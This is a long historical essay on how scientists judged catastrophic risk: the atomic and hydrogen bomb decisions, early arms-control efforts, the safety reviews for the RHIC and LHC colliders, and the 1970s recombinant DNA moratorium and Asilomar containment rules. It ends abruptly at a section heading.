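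In a 1940 memorandum, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls urged the British government to start producing an atomic bomb as soon as possible. The theory was already in print, so Germany might be building the same bomb, and a plant for separating the uranium could be too small to attract attention. They argued that no practical shelter would protect a population and that the best defence was the threat of a similar bomb. Britain could not make one in time if it waited for proof that Germany had succeeded.

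This foresight sped up the bomb's development, but it included a large mistake. Frisch and Peierls estimated the critical mass of uranium-235, the smallest amount that can explode, at about a pound, but a bare sphere needs about 50 kilograms. They named this figure as their one real uncertainty, and the error made the bomb look much easier to build than it was. When the British results finally reached the right American scientists in 1941, they helped turn a slow committee's work into the Manhattan Project.

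Germany never came close to a bomb. By Ord's account, half of the German nuclear physicists cited in the scientific literature before 1933 had emigrated. Ord finds it puzzling that the Americans and British spied so little on a programme whose supposed progress was their main reason for building a bomb. In late 1944, American investigators following the Allied armies found papers in Strasbourg showing how far behind the Germans were. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos around that time because the original reason for the work no longer applied, but nearly everyone else stayed.

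In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted with Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that atomic bombs might be possible. In 1947 Einstein told *Newsweek* that, had he known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing". His decision depended on a belief about Germany that proved false, but that does not make it unreasonable, since nobody in 1939 could rule out a German bomb. The United States might also have built the bomb without his letter. The letter led to a government committee, but Grace found no sign that this committee caused the later acceleration, when US spending on the work rose from about $15 million in the first three years to $1.8 billion in the next three.

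### Bohr's plan and the warnings of 1945

Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and joined the Allied project. He wanted the American and British governments to approach Moscow before the bomb was ready, while the three countries were still allies. In a memorandum of July 1944, which the Nuclear Museum reproduces, he warned that without timely agreement on control, any temporary advantage might be outweighed by "a perpetual menace to human security". According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, Bohr knew openness went against Soviet habits, and therefore thought it essential to consult the Soviet government very early.

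Bohr put his case to Churchill in May 1944 and to Roosevelt in August. On 19 September, Roosevelt and Churchill (1944), in *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, rejected the idea of telling the world about the bomb to seek an agreement, and ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities. ("Tube Alloys" was the code name for the bomb work.) Their secrecy protected less than they thought, because Soviet spies had obtained a summary of the British research in 1941 and later supplied a detailed bomb design. Ord concludes that Bohr's plan had little downside in hindsight, though the two leaders could not have known this, and nobody knows how Stalin would have responded.

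By the summer of 1945, Germany had surrendered and the bomb was nearly finished. In *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945*, seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory tried to change how the government would use it (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They concluded that the American monopoly could last only a few years, and that revealing the bomb would start an arms race unless there was effective international control (La Radioactivité, *The Scientists who opposed dropping atomic bombs on Japan*). They urged the government to treat the bomb's use as a matter of "long-range national policy rather than military expediency" (quoted in Vaynman, 2005), and favoured demonstrating it first on a desert or a barren island. A panel of Oppenheimer, Fermi, Compton and Ernest Lawrence looked for a suitable demonstration and reluctantly concluded that none would work.

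On 17 July 1945, Szilard and 69 others signed a petition asking President Truman to give Japan a chance to surrender on fully stated terms, and to weigh the danger of an arms race, before using the bomb. The petition never reached him. Szilard had earlier met James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, who treated the money already spent as a reason to use the bomb, remarking that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, so the Chicago scientists were right that the American monopoly would not last.

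### The Baruch Plan

After Hiroshima, international control briefly became official American policy. Early in 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, asked a group of consultants for a plan. David Lilienthal chaired the group, and Oppenheimer contributed many of its ideas.

The consultants were sure that inspection alone would fail. If each country ran its own nuclear industry, inspectors would have to detect small diversions of material inside large, lawful plants, and governments would go on suspecting one another. The consultants proposed an international authority that would own the uranium mines and operate every plant capable of making bomb material. Countries could run safer facilities on "denatured" fuel, which would need complicated processing before it could be used in a bomb. This would make inspection easier because any dangerous plant in national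 hands would itself be a violation. The authority would also spread its plants among countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others would have warning and plants on their own territory.

Bernard Baruch, the American representative, presented a modified version to the United Nations in June 1946. He added punishments for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working, so the Soviets would have had to open their territory and stop their own project while the Americans kept about nine bombs and the knowledge to make more. A few days later Andrei Gromyko, for the Soviet Union, proposed that countries first ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks, then work out controls. The Americans would then have had to disarm with no way to check what the Soviets were building.

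The talks failed by the end of 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that any of several causes would have been enough. The two governments had conflicting interests around the world and had distrusted each other since early 1945. By mid-1946, the American administration had given up whatever hope it had in the idea. Still, a country with a monopoly on a weapon had seriously considered giving it up, which Zaidi and Dafoe regard as rare.

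### The 1949 recommendation against the hydrogen bomb

When the Soviet test ended the monopoly, some American officials and physicists wanted to respond with a hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build it. Eight of the nine advisers met on 29 and 30 October 1949, and Oppenheimer chaired the meeting. No member was willing to endorse the proposal.

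The General Advisory Committee (1949) did not oppose all nuclear weapons. Its members recommended more work on tactical atomic bombs and supported "boosters", which use a little fusion fuel to improve a fission bomb. They gave the Super, the proposed hydrogen bomb, a better than even chance of working within five years, but thought that only a full test could show whether a design worked. They could say more about its effects, and expected a bomb some hundreds of times as powerful as existing ones, able to damage hundreds of square miles. If a design could ignite the fuel, designers could make the explosion larger by adding cheap deuterium, limited only by what a plane or ship could carry.

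Six members signed the majority annex, among them Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard. They wanted an unqualified commitment not to build the Super. They wrote that using it would mean deciding to slaughter a vast number of civilians, and that it might become "a weapon of genocide". They did not think American work on it would deter the Soviets, and they argued that if the Soviets ever used such a bomb, the United States could do comparable damage with its large stock of atomic bombs. They also thought the United States might help limit war by setting an example of restraint.

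The annex states that the bomb "should never be produced", but other parts of the report refer only to the present. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* prints an exchange from Oppenheimer's 1954 security clearance hearing, in which he conceded that the annex opposed the whole programme. He added that the advisers had told the commission their opposition could not be "unqualified and permanent".

Fermi and Isidor Rabi signed the minority annex. Their language was harsher, calling the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but their policy was more conditional. They wanted the president to declare the weapon wrong and invite other nations to pledge not to develop it. The pledge would not need inspectors, because any country close to success would have to test its bomb, and other countries could probably detect the test.

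The five commissioners then split three to two against development. Their memorandum to the president, *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949), records both sides. Henry Smyth, one of the three opponents, pointed out that a decision not to build would be easier to reverse than a decision to proceed at full speed. Lilienthal thought the programme would add nothing to American strength and damage the country's efforts for peace. Gordon Dean wanted to approach Moscow secretly about controls first and build the bomb if that failed, because renouncing the bomb would give the Soviets a potential monopoly.

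Strauss (1949), the other dissenter, argued in *Letter to President Harry S Truman* that the Kremlin would not believe a renunciation, and that reversing it later in a tense moment might look like hostile intent. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) called sole Soviet possession "intolerable" and thought that American restraint would not stop anyone else. The committee's majority also doubted that American policy would determine what the Soviets did. The two sides disagreed instead about how much a Soviet lead would matter to a country that already had many atomic bombs.

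*Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (Truman, 1950), issued on 31 January, announced that work would continue on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. In a letter to Lilienthal the same day, Truman directed the commission to determine whether the hydrogen bomb was technically feasible. If the advisers were right that only a full test could settle this, the commission would have to build the weapon to carry out what sounded like an order to study it.

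The forecasts behind this debate had mixed success.

| Forecast in late 1949 | What happened |
|---|---|
| General Advisory Committee: better than even odds of a bomb within five years | The United States exploded a 10-megaton device in November 1952 |
| General Advisory Committee, majority: a Soviet bomb within ten years is "by no means certain" | The Soviets tested a bomb that drew part of its power from fusion in 1953, and a full hydrogen bomb in 1955 |
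| General Advisory Committee: no limit on size except delivery | The Soviets exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons in 1961 |
| General Advisory Committee: smaller versions have no chance of being an economical alternative to fission bombs | Compact hydrogen bombs came to dominate the large arsenals |
| Lilienthal and the other commissioners: perhaps ten bombs might dangerously pollute the atmosphere | Within weeks, Strauss reported new studies that put the number at many hundreds |

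The mistake about smaller bombs shows a limit of judging a technology before it exists. The advisers were assessing a design that nobody ever got to work. In 1951 Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a better one, in which radiation from a fission bomb compresses the fusion fuel. Oppenheimer then dropped his opposition, largely because he thought the Soviets would inevitably build such a bomb, according to Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*.

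York later judged in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the advisers had been basically right. The dates give this view some support. In November 1952 the United States also tested a pure fission bomb of about 500 kilotons, powerful enough to destroy most of a large city, and the Soviets did not have a full hydrogen bomb until three years later. The Americans could have tried restraint for a while without becoming defenceless. It is more doubtful that the Soviets would have joined them. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness.

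### The treaties of 1963 and 1968

The first major limits on nuclear weapons came after they were in service. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It did not cover underground tests because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections to distinguish small explosions from earthquakes. The Americans wanted about seven inspections a year, and the Soviets would accept no more than three.

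The treaty greatly reduced fallout. The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation estimates that the average person's yearly dose from nuclear tests peaked in 1963 at a little over 0.1 millisievert, roughly a twentieth of the natural background. It has since fallen to about 0.005 millisievert. France and China did not sign the treaty and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. The treaty did little to slow weapons development, because testing moved underground. More than 1,400 of the roughly 2,050 nuclear tests since 1945 took place after 1963.

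Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted international inspection of their nuclear materials. The five that had them promised to negotiate towards disarmament. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but only nine have it today. The treaty is only part of the reason, because many countries also relied on American protection or found the bomb too expensive. Of the nine, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea joined and then left.

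The arsenals kept growing after the promise to disarm, from about 39,000 warheads in 1968 to some 70,000 in 1986. They have since shrunk to about 12,000, mostly because of later agreements and the end of the Cold War. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. Inspections stopped in 2020, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 with no replacement.

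### Rivalry, verification and power

One explanation for the early failures is that the scientists lacked power in their own governments. In *Linkpost*, a review of a study by Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis, Langosco (2022) accepts that people who want influence need to understand the institutions they deal with, but is not fully convinced that they must make the decisions themselves. Szilard's petition is consistent with the need to understand institutions. The defeat of the advisers of 1949 is harder to explain this way, because they had official standing and the support of three of the five commissioners. Even the power to decide US policy would not have let them decide Soviet policy.

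Rivalry between governments explains more, but it did not rule out agreement. The two superpowers signed the 1963 treaty about ten months after the Cuban missile crisis had brought them close to war. Each could monitor the other for banned tests from outside its borders, and both already had the hydrogen bomb, so neither had to accept falling behind.

The lack of a way to verify promises was a serious obstacle in 1939, 1940 and 1946. It was a smaller one in 1949, when the commissioners themselves believed that the United States would detect a first Soviet test of a hydrogen bomb. Truman still did not try the pledge that Fermi and Rabi proposed. If the Americans had detected a test, they would have learned that they were behind, but no authority could have made the Soviets give the weapon up. Verification without enforcement is enough only if the side that kept its promise can catch up before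 the other side gains much from cheating. Most of the advisers thought the American stock of atomic bombs provided that time, but the Joint Chiefs were unwilling to depend on it.

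## Safety reports for particle colliders

In 1999, physicists again had to show that an experiment would not destroy the world, but this time they had no wartime deadline and outsiders could check their work. Brookhaven National Laboratory, on Long Island, was about to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which accelerates gold nuclei to nearly the speed of light and smashes them together. Nobody had ever seen the events that people feared, so physicists could not estimate the risk from past accidents. Instead, they looked for places where similar collisions had already happened naturally.

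*The Black Hole Case*, by the legal scholar Johnson (2009), traces the scare to the letters page of *Scientific American*. A reader named Walter Wagner asked whether RHIC might create black holes. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it would not, but said it might produce "strangelets". He called a disaster from them "not plausible". Brookhaven's director then asked four physicists, including Wilczek, for a report, which they finished in September 1999, when the collider was almost ready. Three theorists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, wrote a separate paper.

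### The feared events

Protons and neutrons consist mainly of two kinds of quark, called up and down. Some theorists think that matter containing a third kind, the strange quark, might be more stable than ordinary nuclei. A strangelet would be a tiny lump of this matter. A positively charged strangelet would gather electrons, as a nucleus does, and sit harmlessly in whatever material it landed in. A negatively charged one would attract the positive nuclei around it, absorb them and keep growing. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, calculated that once it reached about 0.3 billionths of a gram, it would sink to the centre of the Earth. It might eventually turn the planet into a ball about 100 metres in radius.

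*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the revised Brookhaven report by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, lists four conditions that would all have to be met for strange matter to cause a disaster. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it (strangelets) would have to last long enough to do harm, a collision would have to be able to make one, and the strangelet would have to be negatively charged. The four physicists thought each condition unlikely. They also expected RHIC to be less likely to make strangelets than the lower-energy machines that had already run without incident.

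A black hole forms when enough mass or energy is squeezed into a small enough space. Under the standard theory of gravity, RHIC's collisions would fall far short of that threshold. Even by a conservative estimate, gravity in these collisions would be about 10⁻²² times as strong as the nuclear force.

Vacuum decay would be worse than either, because its effects would extend beyond the Earth. In modern physics, empty space has a structure and may exist in several states, roughly as water can be liquid or ice. If the present state is not the most stable one, a violent enough collision might shift a small region into a more stable one. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

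### Bounds from cosmic rays and the Moon

Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, mostly atomic nuclei, and some have far more energy than any collider can supply. In 1983, Piet Hut and Martin Rees used them to put a limit on vacuum decay. They estimated that about 10⁴⁷ collisions comparable to RHIC's had taken place in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years. If 10⁴⁷ collisions had not triggered the decay, the chance that RHIC would do so was at most about

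2 × 10¹¹ / 10⁴⁷ = 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes a gap in the argument. Observers can exist only in places that have survived, however common such disasters are elsewhere, so our own survival is poor evidence that they are rare. In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected for this with a model of when planets form, and put the risk from accelerators below 10⁻¹² a year. That limit is still tiny, but it is more than 20 orders of magnitude higher than the original figure. RHIC had been running for five years before anyone made this correction.

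For strangelets, the Brookhaven review used evidence from the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it from cosmic rays. Iron nuclei in cosmic rays strike iron nuclei on its surface about 60 billion times a second, at energies at least as high as those of an older Brookhaven accelerator. Over 5 billion years, that makes about 10²⁸ collisions, and none has destroyed the Moon.

However, a cosmic ray hits a nucleus that is standing still, so whatever the collision produces flies onward at nearly the speed of light and would probably break up against other nuclei. RHIC's nuclei meet head-on, which could leave a strangelet almost at rest and able to start absorbing matter. Dar and colleagues therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Slow strangelets made there would drift into the gas clouds that form stars, and each would destroy its star in something like a supernova.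 A typical galaxy has fewer than about five supernovae in a thousand years, so the chance of making a dangerous strangelet in one collision could not exceed about 10⁻¹⁹. With 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year at RHIC, the yearly risk was at most

10⁻¹⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 2 × 10⁻⁹,

or 2 in 100 million over ten years.

This bound also has a loophole, because a strangelet might last longer than a ten-millionth of a second but decay long before a star could form around it. Such a strangelet would be harmless in space but possibly deadly at Brookhaven. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, found several such loopholes, some of them new, though none affected the theoretical reasons for thinking that dangerous strangelets do not exist.

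### Kent's criticism

In his better-known objection, Kent accepts the bounds but questions whether they are small enough. A risk that sounds negligible for one person may not be when everyone faces it at once. Kent multiplied the bounds by the world's population, then about 6 billion. The table applies his method to all five published figures.

| Evidence and assumptions | Bound on the risk over ten years | Expected deaths at the bound |
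|---|---|---|
| Moon, least cautious | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
| Moon, intermediate | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| Moon, most cautious | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |
| Supernovae, fast destruction of the Earth | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 |
| Faint "strange" stars, slow destruction of the Earth | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |

Kent argued that no government would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 bystanders, so a bound that allows an expected 120 deaths cannot be reassuring by itself. Alvaro De Rújula, one of the CERN theorists, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability of a catastrophe by the number of people it would kill. But this is the ordinary method of risk analysis, and anyone who is averse to risking large losses should want a stricter test.

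Kent also compared the bounds with British rules for nuclear waste, which capped the risk of an accident that might kill about five people at one in a million per year. Killing everyone is about a billion times worse, so the matching limit would be 10⁻¹⁵ a year. The supernova bound is 2 million times that limit. Counting future generations would lower the limit to about 10⁻²².

Some people at CERN and Brookhaven proposed a looser standard, which would accept an experiment if it were less likely to end humanity than an asteroid, a risk of roughly one in a billion per year. Kent replied that an unavoidable natural risk does not normally entitle anyone to impose an avoidable one on others. A fairer objection is that Kent's limit leaves out the benefits of physics, which might include discoveries that save many lives. He partly accepted this, but pointed out that the laboratories had called the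 risk negligible rather than arguing that it was worth taking.

The first version of the Brookhaven report gave a most cautious bound of 1 in 10,000 and described it as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, a revised version improved the bound by a factor of ten, dropped the description, and stated that it was not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. Kent understood that the US government had approved the start of RHIC partly because of the original version. As far as he knew, Brookhaven never sought a new authorisation, and in April 2003 its website still directed readers to the uncorrected report.

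Kent later guessed how four able physicists had made this mistake. On their most cautious assumptions, if RHIC were nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, cosmic rays would already have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon. The Moon's chance of surviving would have been e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, effectively zero. But if the risk at RHIC were 1 in 10,000, the expected number of dangerous strangelets would be one, and the Moon's chance of surviving would be e⁻¹, or 37 per cent. The Moon's survival is therefore overwhelming evidence against a near-certain catastrophe but very weak evidence against a 1 in 10,000 risk.

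Kent's own paper also contained a slip, giving the most cautious bound as twice its true value until he corrected it in 2015 after a query from Johnson.

All these figures are upper limits. Kent stressed that the true risk is exactly zero if current theory is right, and his criticism applies only to the claim that the cosmic-ray evidence was enough without the theory. In their revised report, Jaffe and colleagues wrote that the cosmic-ray evidence was not central to their case and that they ultimately relied on the theory. Kent thought this might be defensible but pointed out that they had originally made a different case to the public.

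### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Relying on theory raises a further problem, because the theorists may have made a mistake. Ord and colleagues put this into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. The catastrophe can happen with the argument sound or with it flawed, so

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

By the definition of conditional probability, this becomes

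P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A),

where the bar means "given that". A safety report supplies only P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe if its own reasoning is correct.

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a serious flaw. The first term is then almost exactly 10⁻⁹. The second depends on how likely a catastrophe would be if the argument failed. The table uses three values for this probability and the 2008 population of 6.5 billion.

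| P(X\|not A) | Second term | Total risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ | about 10⁻⁷ | about 660 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 13 |
| 1 in 100 million | 10⁻¹² | about 10⁻⁹ | 6.5 |

In the top row, the second term is a hundred times larger than the first, so lowering the report's own estimate further would hardly change the total. In the bottom row, the second term no longer matters.

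A 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw in the report is a low estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the best journals. Physics papers may be more reliable, but the supernova argument takes around 30 steps, and even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step adds up to 0.3 per cent. The calculation may contain a slip, the model may leave something out, as the designers of Castle Bravo left out lithium-7, or the underlying theory may be wrong.

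P(X|not A), the probability of a catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed, is the harder number to estimate. A flawed argument does not make an experiment dangerous, and most mistakes in the Brookhaven report would have left the world just as safe. Ord and colleagues concede that nobody has much idea what value to use, and they conclude that anyone who relies on a very low one should justify it.

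### The physicists' reply and the Large Hadron Collider

The physicists argued that a disaster would require several well-supported ideas to fail at once. If two safety arguments are independent and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 100 million. With the top row's 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe after a failure, the second term drops to 10⁻¹¹, well below the report's estimate. Jaffe and colleagues added that no limit is possible if critics may assume arbitrarily bad physics. The weak point is the assumption that the arguments are independent. As Kent observed, the cosmic-ray bounds also depend on theory about how strangelets would form and travel, so one theoretical mistake could damage both arguments.

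This reply was harder to defend for CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 27-kilometre ring under the Swiss-French border, because the reasons for calling it safe kept changing. The 1999 Brookhaven report had said that no accelerator in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that advances in string theory later undermined Wilczek's assumptions about this. According to Johnson, Steven Giddings, a physicist in California, suggested in 2001 that the LHC might produce a black hole every second if space has extra hidden dimensions.

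A CERN panel accepted this possibility in 2003 but said that such black holes would evaporate at once by emitting Hawking radiation, which theory predicts but nobody has observed. The next year William Unruh, who had helped establish that theory, wrote with a colleague that the theory's application to real black holes "remains an open question". Unruh later said that physics would have to be very weird for black holes not to evaporate, but CERN now wanted an argument that did not depend on evaporation.

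Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano of CERN supplied one in 2008, and CERN based its new safety report on it. Their argument has three layers, each meant to hold if the one before it fails:

1. Several different physical theories imply that microscopic black holes decay almost immediately.
2. If they do not decay, those that keep an electric charge would be slowed by ordinary matter. Cosmic rays would have left such black holes inside the Earth long ago, and the Earth has survived. The LHC could therefore add a new danger only if black holes lost their charge but did not decay, and current physics suggests that the two do not go together.
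3. If stable, neutral black holes exist after all, most versions would take billions of years to consume the Earth. With only one or two extra dimensions the time could be much shorter, possibly 300,000 years. But then cosmic rays would also have planted black holes in white dwarfs, which are stars dense enough to trap them, and would have destroyed those stars. Giddings and Mangano identified eight white dwarfs with the right mass, age and magnetic field that are still there.

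Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". Ord and colleagues praised the report's layered argument because it reduces the chance that a single mistake would invalidate the whole case. They still thought the report should not settle the question. If the acceptable limit were 1,000 expected deaths and the chance of a flaw in the argument were 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent, and nobody had shown that it was.

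Two confident arguments about black holes weakened within five years, which makes a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw look optimistic. Yet each time, physicists looked again and still found no danger, which is some reason to think that P(X|not A) is low. The third layer is the most persuasive because it assumes most of what the critics feared and then checks the result against real stars. It too depends on observations that could be wrong, and the data on five of the eight white dwarfs came from a single paper.

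The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga objected that the smallest black holes might pass through a white dwarf without being trapped. Giddings and Mangano answered another of Plaga's arguments within three weeks. According to Johnson, they had not replied to this objection by late 2009.

### Who judged whom

Nearly everyone who assessed these colliders had some stake in them. Johnson reports that members of the Brookhaven panel went on to do experiments at RHIC. The CERN theorists who defended RHIC worked for a laboratory that was planning similar collisions. CERN described its 2003 panel as independent, although one of the six members was a CERN physicist. All five members of the 2008 group came from CERN's theory division, and one of them, Mangano, helped judge a safety case that rested on his own paper. Giddings had already been granted a visiting post at CERN.

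The claims also grew stronger as they moved up the organisation. Giddings and Mangano found no significant risk, the safety group wrote of "no conceivable danger", and the committee above it said that the work excluded any possibility of danger.

Physicists and their children would die with everyone else, so there is no reason to suspect them of knowingly hiding a disaster. They are more likely to accept a higher risk than the public would, though still a small one, because they value the results more and their careers depend on them. The "comfortable" 1 in 10,000 is consistent with that concern. The physicist Francesco Calogero discussed RHIC privately with colleagues and found most of them more concerned with public relations than with complete objectivity. He proposed pairing a neutral assessment with a red team, the precaution that Ord thinks the Manhattan Project could have taken.

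Few people other than particle physicists can follow the work, so complete outsiders could hardly have done it. But Kent, a physicist with no part in either machine, found the errors by reading the published reports, which nobody could have done with the secret calculations of the 1940s. Publication partly made up for the conflict of interest, but only once the collider was ready and a delay would have been expensive. Kent wanted laboratories to agree on an acceptable risk, and to begin the research needed to meet it, well before they planned to run an experiment.

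In August 2008 CERN's John Ellis told colleagues that the best way to end the argument about safety was "to get the LHC working". Running the collider would not have proved much, since a slow-growing black hole could go unnoticed for thousands of years. A few weeks later a faulty electrical connection caused a large helium leak and tore part of the machine from its floor anchors, delaying the first collisions by more than a year. This was an ordinary engineering fault of a kind that often appears only when a machine is switched on.

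### Why the courts did not decide

Opponents of the LHC sued in several places, but no court ruled on whether it was safe. A Swiss court dismissed one case because treaties protect CERN from lawsuits in its host countries. The European Court of Human Rights refused an emergency request in an email that gave no reasons. In Hawaii, Wagner and a co-plaintiff sued the US Department of Energy for an environmental review. The judge remarked that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but ruled in 2008 that American funding did not give the court jurisdiction.

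Johnson argues that a court with jurisdiction would also have struggled. An American judge asked to halt an activity before trial may weigh the harm on each side, and the end of the world outweighs any delay to research. The decision then depends on whether the plaintiffs have raised a serious question, which a judge cannot settle by checking the physics. The usual tests for expert evidence do not help much either. One test is whether a theory can be tested, but testing it here means running the experiment that the plaintiffs want to stop. Another is whether other scientists accept the theory, but those scientists belong to the community whose judgement is in dispute.

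Cost-benefit analysis was just as fragile. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner valued RHIC's benefits at $2.1 billion and its costs at $1.7 billion. He also assumed a 1 in a million chance over ten years of a $500 trillion loss. That adds an expected loss of $500 million, which gives RHIC a net loss of $100 million. Johnson replaced two of Posner's guesses with others that seemed equally reasonable and got a net benefit of $1.1 billion.

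Johnson proposes that judges examine what they are good at assessing, such as how new the theory is, how often earlier assurances have failed, and who paid the experts. This would have exposed the conflicts of interest at CERN, but a judge still would not have known how likely a disaster was. Johnson thought a disaster very unlikely and did not say whether a court should have stopped the collider.

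## Research halted in advance: recombinant DNA and mirror life

In 1974, two years after the first reports of a technique for moving genes between species, molecular biologists stopped some of their own experiments until they had worked out rules for them. They were attempting something close to the early agreement on risk that Kent later wanted from physicists. In December 2024, another group of scientists asked for a halt at a much earlier stage, when the organism they feared was probably at least a decade away.

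### Mertz's experiment

Many bacteria carry plasmids, small loops of DNA separate from their main chromosome. A biologist can cut a plasmid open with an enzyme, join it to a piece of DNA from another species and put the loop back into a bacterium, which copies the loop each time it divides. The combined DNA is called recombinant DNA. Talbot (1983), in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, points out that the foreign piece usually amounts to one gene or less, in a cell with thousands of its own.

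The first objection came from Robert Pollack, an instructor on a summer course. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, mentioned on the course that she planned to put genes from the tumour virus SV40 into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reports that Pollack insisted the work stop because the bacteria might carry a cancer gene through the human population. Berg at first saw no real danger, but Mertz, who had not seriously considered the risk before, gave up the plan.

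In 1973 another of Berg's students, John Morrow, worked with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer to copy frog DNA in bacteria. It now seemed possible to copy genes from any species this way. Scientists at a conference that year voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences for advice, and the academy put Berg in charge of a committee.

### The letter of July 1974

Berg and ten colleagues published their answer as an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). They asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment:

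- giving bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that those bacteria did not already have
- joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

They asked scientists only to think carefully about experiments with ordinary animal DNA. They also called for an international meeting and an advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much American biology. They conceded that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that worthwhile research would suffer.

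Cohen and Boyer, who had done the key experiments, both signed. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested, but every laboratory observed the seven-month moratorium.

### Matching containment to risk

About 150 scientists from 15 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide whether to lift the moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments. Few if any thought the technique was free of risk, and nobody could quantify the danger. The organisers' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) proposed that most work should resume, with containment matched as closely as possible to the estimated risk. Containment standards would start strict and change as people learned more.

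| Estimated risk | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates airborne droplets |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from mammals, birds or animal viruses into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure that keeps leaks inside, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
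| High | Work whose product could cause severe disease or ecological damage | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |
| Too dangerous for now | Copying toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes; large cultures making harmful products | Deferred |

The new idea in this scheme was biological containment, which meant using bacteria that could not live outside the laboratory. Walls and filters depend on people using them properly, but such bacteria are much less dangerous if somebody makes a mistake. Researchers could make *E. coli* dependent on nutrients that are scarce in nature and sensitive to sunlight and to the bile in the gut. The organisers expected such strains to improve safety "by many orders of magnitude", although the strains were still being developed at the time of the meeting.

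The NIH's new advisory committee first met the day after the conference. The rules the agency issued in the summer of 1976 were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations they replaced. They set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three of biological containment, EK1 to EK3, and assigned each kind of experiment a minimum level of each. P1 was an ordinary hospital laboratory. At P4, scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. Researchers who wanted a strain approved for the higher biological levels had to submit data on how well it survived.

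The rules were mandatory only for the NIH's own laboratories, its grantees and its contractors, but other federal agencies soon adopted them and most companies followed them voluntarily. The European Molecular Biology Organization helped shape guidelines on both sides of the Atlantic, as Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025) describe in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*.

### Testing the fears

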